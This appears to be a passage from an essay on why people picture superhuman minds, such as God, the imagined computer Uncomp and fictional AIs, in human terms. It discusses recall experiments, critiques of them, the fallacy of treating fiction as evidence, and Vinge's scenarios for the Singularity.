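Barrett and Keil also tried the recall test with a superhuman machine. Another 15 students heard the same stories, now about Uncomp, a computer that the United Nations has built by the year 4093 to do good in the world. Its tiny sensors and devices for moving things cover every square centimetre of the earth. They never move, Uncomp has no central processor, and it can do many things in many places at once. The students heard this description twice, and only one made a mistake in a quiz on it. But in the recall test they got only 49.1 per cent of the statements about Uncomp right, against 81.5 per cent of the plain facts. Some remembered Uncomp moving from place to place.

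After adjusting for how well each group remembered the plain facts, the students made Uncomp less human than God. Their score on Uncomp was also close to chance, so they may have been confused about it rather than picturing a person. Barrett and Keil suggest that the idea was too new and complicated to use while following a story. Either way, people who had just passed a test on a non-human mind could not keep the idea in mind for a hundred words.

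In a second study, 81 students in five groups had the stories in front of them and could take as long as they liked. The scores below are percentages of each student's own accuracy on the plain facts.

| Main character | Preparation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Superman | None | 46.1 |
| God | An instruction to think of God as "radically different from a human" | 55.9 |
| God | None | 62.2 |
| God | A survey about God's unusual properties | 76.6 |
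| Mog, Beebo and Swek, three invented beings | Descriptions of similar properties, which students could look back at | 92.5 |

Telling students that God was radically different from a human didn't reduce their mistakes at all. Giving them a list of exactly how the fictional beings Mog, Beebo and Swek differ from humans, to keep beside the story, removed nearly all the mistakes. Novelists usually just say that a mind is radically different, or list the differences once and expect readers to remember them two hundred pages later. A reader who knows that one of Banks's Minds can hold thousands of conversations at once may still picture it giving a single character its full attention.

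Barrett and Keil overstated their result when they concluded that students treated God no differently from Superman unless the survey had prepared them. God scored 16 points higher, and with 16 students in each group, a gap that large would appear by chance only about 7 times in 100. A bigger study might well have found that people think of God as less limited than Superman.

### Blaming the storyteller

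Westh (2011), in *Anthropomorphism in god concepts*, thinks the stories themselves suggested a humanlike God. In the river story, the sentence about the other prayer begins with "Though", which implies that one fact might have been expected to prevent the other. Answering a distant prayer would get in the way of a quick rescue only if God had to travel or finish one job before starting the next, so a competent reader would infer from the wording that God is limited. One student wrote that the story "suggests that God cannot listen to more than one prayer at a time".

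Westh also criticises the popular explanation that people fall back on a simple, human God when they have to think fast. The students in the second study had plenty of time and the text in front of them, and those who read about God without the survey still made many mistakes. Barrett found a similar pattern among Hindus in 1998, but he used the same kind of task, so the objection about wording applies to his result too. Westh proposed running the test again without the misleading words, and expected far fewer mistakes, but not none.

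If he is right, novelists aren't much better off. They can avoid any one word, but they still tell stories with words like "then", "noticed" and "turned to", and their characters have to want things. Westh mentions the Babylonian god Girra, who was identified with fire in rituals but was completely human in narrative texts. Storytelling may humanise a superhuman mind even before readers add human traits of their own.

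### The part that stays human

These experiments are mostly about where God is and how much God can attend to. They can't show whether readers also give a superhuman character human motives, because the stories already describe God as enjoying smells and being pleased by kindness. In one study in *Attributes of God* (2016), people judged which human properties God could have, and they chose psychological ones significantly more often than bodily ones. So an author who takes away a character's body may have removed only the human traits that readers find easiest to give up.

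In *What Does God Know?* (2012), Benjamin Purzycki and colleagues timed people's answers to questions about the knowledge of God, Santa Claus, an invented government that watches everyone, and aliens who know everything but never interfere. People answered faster when the question concerned socially important information, such as somebody's bad behaviour, than when it concerned neutral facts, but only for agents that could punish. An all-knowing mind would know the number of leaves on a tree as well as it knows about a theft, and the participants may have believed this, since they differed in how fast they answered and not necessarily in what they thought. Still, the result suggests that we think about an all-knowing mind much as we would about a well-informed neighbour, considering first what it might hold against us.

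Shaman and colleagues (2018), in *Anthropomorphic Concepts of God*, describe anthropomorphism as drawing conclusions about something from one's idea of a human or an agent rather than from evidence about the thing itself. Yudkowsky tried to explain why people don't notice themselves doing this in a 2008 essay, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. Our ancestors needed to predict other people, and could do so by imagining themselves in the other person's place, because all human minds are built in much the same way. We notice how people differ but take for granted what they share, so when we use the same method on a nonhuman mind, we assume without realizing it that the mind has those shared traits too.

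Yudkowsky's best example is the cover of an old science fiction magazine, on which a giant insect carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found her attractive and took this to be a fact about her, so he presumably never asked himself whether an insect would find her attractive too. Yudkowsky also cited the Uncomp experiment as evidence that people picture a machine as human even when they believe it isn't.

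The experiments support him on the lack of awareness, since the students distorted the stories without realising it. They support his explanation less strongly. Westh observes that some of the limits in the test, such as being in only one place at a time, apply to any physical object. Students who thought Uncomp moved around may have been treating it as an object, like a lorry, rather than as a person.

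### Evidence that somebody made up

*The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007) opens with Yudkowsky's complaint that, more than half the time he tried to introduce the subject of advanced AI, people first responded by mentioning *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. They didn't believe the films, but they treated them as cases from history. Someone would ask whether a very clever AI hadn't led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if asking about a real war on another planet. The film isn't evidence in the way a real war would be, because a screenwriter was free to choose how it turned out.

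Yudkowsky also objected that stories cannot express probabilities. A forecaster can say that a weapon has a 30 per cent chance of being a titanium sword and a 20 per cent chance of being an iron crowbar, but a novelist has to choose one weapon. Each such choice makes the story more vivid but less likely to come true. If a scenario contains ten independent details, each 80 per cent likely, the chance that all ten are right is 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent.

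A film can also make us consider a possibility that we have no other reason to consider. Suppose a scenario is so specific that it is one of 2^100 equally likely futures. Each bit of evidence halves the number of futures that remain, so 98 bits narrow them to four, and two more identify the right one. Nearly all the evidence is needed just to reach that short list. Yudkowsky argued that people who ask whether AIs will keep us in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, have put the idea on the short list without any of this evidence. Nobody can count the possible futures, and they aren't equally likely, but his point doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

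Bostrom had already suggested in *Existential Risks* (2002) that if we get our ideas about the future largely from films and novels, we may overestimate the chances of whatever makes a good story. He asked when anybody had last seen a film in which humankind went extinct without warning. Heroes who defeat an invasion of monsters are more fun to watch, even if sudden extinction is much more probable. He advised giving more credence to boring possibilities and less to dramatic ones.

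Bostrom supposed that this "good-story bias" exists but didn't measure it. There is some evidence that people can come to believe what they read in fiction. In a 2003 experiment by Elizabeth Marsh and colleagues, people read stories containing claims that the researchers had invented, and some later said they had known them before reading the stories. This doesn't show whether films change anyone's estimate of something as large as the end of the world.

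The bias would affect our picture of superhuman minds because a novelist usually needs one that deals with people, can talk to them and leaves them some chance of winning. Vinge admitted that he made Rabbit too recognisable for such reasons. If authors would have given their superhuman minds these features whatever they expected of real ones, we can't infer even the authors' expectations from the features.

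Vinge distrusted some attractive stories about the real future too. When Yudkowsky argued in 1998 that the Singularity was both good and nearly inevitable, Vinge replied that he wanted to agree, but that many of the most successful ideologies had made the same two claims about themselves, whether or not they were true. He added that such claims are sometimes true. Dramatic stories can also turn out to be true. H. G. Wells described "atomic bombs" in a 1914 novel, which was never a reason to think that nobody would build one.

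### Novels as long thought experiments

Philosophers often reason from invented cases, such as whether you should divert a runaway trolley to kill one person and save five, and they generally accept these cases even though the events never happened. De Smedt and De Cruz (2015) argue in *The epistemic value of speculative fiction* that science fiction and fantasy do the same kind of work, and sometimes do it better. Thought experiments and speculative fiction both rely on our ability to imagine the future and to ask what would happen if something were different. But a philosopher's case is usually only a paragraph long and barely describes its characters.

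De Smedt and De Cruz think the detail in fiction is worth having. In Joe Haldeman's *The Forever War* (1974), soldiers travel so fast that centuries pass on Earth while they age a few months. Haldeman works out what this would do to food prices, medicine, sexual customs and language, and his soldiers are more foreign at home after each tour of duty. A physics lecture on the same effect would probably leave all this out. De Smedt and De Cruz also cite an experiment in which people who read fiction were afterwards more comfortable with open questions than people who read non-fiction of similar length.

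*Thought Experiments, Fictions, and Irrelevant Details* argues the opposite, that the same detail should make a novel bias readers more than a short philosophical case does. A good experiment removes everything that might affect the result except the thing being tested, and a novel is full of such things. Philosophers' own cases can bias readers too. De Smedt and De Cruz report that even professional philosophers judge versions of the trolley case differently depending on which they read first.

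Detail seems to help us discover consequences we hadn't thought of, but to get in the way of judging whether they really follow. De Smedt and De Cruz value novels partly because they draw us into the characters' feelings, which helps us understand what a policy would do to human beings. When the character is superhuman, though, being drawn in encourages the habit Yudkowsky warned about. So fiction is probably a better guide to living alongside superhuman minds than to the minds themselves. Chiang's cheerful editor, whose human colleagues can only study other people's discoveries, may be a good example of what fiction can show us about living alongside them.

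Authors may learn more from these stories than their readers do. Uckelman (2024), in *Fiction Writing as Philosophical Methodology*, complains that philosophers have focused on finished stories and neglected the process of writing them. Vinge's experience supports her point, since he came across the problem of superhuman minds while planning a story about one. He learned that such minds are hard to imagine, though not what they would be like.

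### Scenarios that contradict each other

Vinge made a modest claim for his speculation. He told David Brin in 1998 that he didn't know what the future held, but that playing with plausible scenarios was fun and could provide "guidance as to symptoms to watch for". He didn't mind that his scenarios contradicted one another. In the message that Hanson forwarded that September, Vinge ranked several of them while calling it "really foolish" to bet. He thought it most likely that superhuman intelligence would emerge very suddenly from a great many small, connected computers. He ranked second the possibility that there would be no Singularity, because people would never learn to manage complicated software.

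At most one of these scenarios can happen, but comparing them is useful because a symptom is informative only if it differs between them. Vinge asked his readers to imagine that it was 2050, no superhuman machine had arrived, and they had to write an essay explaining why this had been obvious all along. His own explanation was that better hardware brings ever smaller gains in software, a rule he called Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law. If so, one huge computer project after another would fail. But he pointed out that some would also fail on the way to the Singularity, so we could learn little from a few expensive failures.

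He thought it would be more informative to watch how people built their most powerful systems. If they went on designing programs whose behaviour was fully determined in advance, he would bet on the Counterpoint. If they turned to methods more like biology, with less predictable results, he would expect the Singularity. In that case, he wrote, within ten or fifteen years the best way to describe the most powerful systems might be as animals. (He thought people would accept such a system even where lives depended on it, and mentioned Lassie.)

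This was a bold claim in 1998, and it has held up well. In 2012, a neural network, which learned from examples instead of following rules programmers had written, easily won the leading contest in image recognition. Developers have trained their most capable AI systems from data ever since. The symptom, however, helps decide only between the two scenarios Vinge compared. It counts against a future in which people write all their software by hand, but it doesn't show whether trained systems will become strongly superhuman or stop improving well before that.

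### What Tunç Blumenthal can tell us

Yudkowsky himself once treated fiction as evidence. Somebody in a discussion said that Vinge didn't seem to think connecting brains to computers would increase intelligence much, and cited Tunç Blumenthal, who comes from further in the future than any other character in *Marooned in Realtime* but doesn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Blumenthal had lost most of his hardware and was crippled, then realised that he was defending the abilities of a fictional character.

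We cannot use Vinge's character Blumenthal to test the claim that linking a brain to a computer would add little to a person's intelligence. Vinge stipulated that Blumenthal was the most advanced traveller, had lost most of his equipment, and was not very impressive without it. Readers have to accept these details as true of the character, but they provide no information about real brains.

If a person's extra ability depends on equipment outside his head, he loses the ability when he loses the equipment, so his weakness afterwards doesn't show how capable he was before. Yudkowsky's reply was right about this, and the same reasoning would apply to a real person. It refutes the argument from Blumenthal but doesn't show that brain links would work. Norman, the chimpanzee in "Bookworm, Run!", also loses his cleverness when he gets too far from his computer, but he isn't further evidence, because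 Vinge used the same premise twice.

The rest needs support from outside the novel. We would have to know whether a brain-computer link could improve thinking at all, how much of the extra thinking would happen in the machine, and whether a brain used to the link would return to normal without it. The links implanted so far mostly help people with paralysis move a cursor or communicate, so we can learn little from them about making a healthy person cleverer.

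Blumenthal isn't good evidence of Vinge's opinion either. Yudkowsky allows that an author's choices can be some evidence of what the author expects. But *Marooned in Realtime* is a murder mystery, and Blumenthal with all his powers could presumably have solved it on the first day, so Vinge needed him to be weak, whatever Vinge thought about brain links. Vinge gives his opinion in the 1993 paper, which lists close links between people and computers as one of four routes to superhuman intelligence.
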